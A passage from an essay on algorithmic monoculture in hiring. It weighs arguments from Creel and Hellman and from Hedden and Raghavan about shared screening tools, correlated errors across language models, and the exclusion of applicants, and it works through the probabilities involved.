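For example, if both firms use their own methods, the firm that chooses first hires her 80 per cent of the time. The firm that chooses second can hire her only if the first has missed her, so it hires her 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, of the time. The average of the two is 48 per cent. If both use the shared algorithm, the firm that chooses second never hires her, because whenever the first firm misses her, the second does too.

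Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring the candidate falls from 48 to 45 per cent, and her chance of getting a job falls from 96 to 90 per cent. The market loses the second assessment that independent methods provided, because neither firm has a reason to keep its own method.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer does not usually wrong an applicant, since a firm may choose badly or for silly reasons so long as it does not discriminate unlawfully. They argue that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same rule shuts an applicant out of a large share of opportunities, even if she does not belong to a protected group. For example, a model might mark down CVs with unusual layouts. This would be a nuisance to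 an applicant if one company used the model, but could keep her out of work if every company did.

Creel and Hellman propose introducing some randomness. Suppose each of the five employers that share the tool has a person read a random 10 per cent of the applications the tool rejects. The chance that nobody reads a particular rejected application at any of the five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the share of qualified applicants whom the tool excludes without a person reading their application falls from 20 to about 12 per cent. The British regulator does not count such spot checks as human involvement in every applicant's decision, but they would give many people a chance they otherwise lack.

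### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could also buy different tools, but that helps only if the tools make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 language models and found that they often err together. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems.

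The effect on applicants can be large. Suppose five employers use five different models, each of which wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants. Half of each model's mistakes affect the same people, perhaps because all five models learned from similar text, and the rest are independent. Then just over 10 per cent of qualified applicants are rejected by all five. That is about half the rate if all five employers used one tool, but more than 300 times the rate if the models' mistakes were independent.

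*Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that correlated biases in language models make some groups more likely than others to be rejected by every employer. If every model slightly undervalues the same group, its members are more likely to be at a disadvantage wherever they apply. Both works study models rather than real hiring markets, where employers also use referrals, interviews and their own criteria.

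### The case for sharing a tool

Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that the worry about exclusion is overstated (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). They point out that examples with a fixed threshold imply that there are more jobs when employers use different tools. In the five-employer example, 9,997 qualified people pass at least one screen with independent tools and only 8,000 with a shared one. But if there are 8,000 jobs, 2,000 of the 10,000 qualified people will be without one either way, and sharing a tool only changes who they are. A firm whose favourite candidate has gone elsewhere will also move down its list, so someone rejected by one firm need not be rejected by all.

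This is a good correction to the arithmetic, but it still matters who misses out. If the same people lose every year, they suffer long-term unemployment instead of an occasional setback. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. Whether they change enough to help depends on the algorithm's mistake. A model that marks people down for a gap in employment may keep doing so for years, because someone who was once ill cannot remove the gap from her history.

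They also argue that one shared tool makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because hiring outcomes follow directly from one ranking rather than from how many rankings interact and which firm hires first. *Mobley* supports this to some extent. Thousands of people can seek to bring one case because they allege that one system screened them all, and if they win, one change could help applicants at many employers. Workday's best defence against the collective is that its software does not work the same way everywhere. But a shared tool is easier to audit only if somebody has the data and the duty to do it, and New York's experience suggests that neither is guaranteed.

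The strongest argument for sharing estimates is that it can improve accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1. Each firm's estimate of a candidate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms using independent estimates hired better candidates on average than firms sharing a single estimate, but firms did best when they shared an average of everyone's estimates. Averaging 25 independent estimates reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.5/√25, or 0.1.

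Shared mistakes limit this gain. If *n* estimates each have an error variance of σ², and a fraction ρ of it is common to all of them, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

When 25 firms have half of the variance in common, averaging lowers the standard deviation only from 0.5 to about 0.36. Averaging several language models trained on similar data may add little, while information that the others lack, such as a work sample, could add much more. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining many tools is practical, because someone must pay to collect the information and build each tool. They think competition will help, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom a shared tool misses.

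The objection they find most compelling is that a shared tool may stop learning about unfamiliar candidates. If the first few recruiters scroll past a profile, a platform may take this as a sign of low quality and stop showing it, so nobody finds out if that was a mistake. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options with unknown average rewards, always taking the one with the better record so far. People failed to identify the better option more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own. With a shared record, bad early results could make everyone abandon a good option, whereas with separate records another group might still be trying it.
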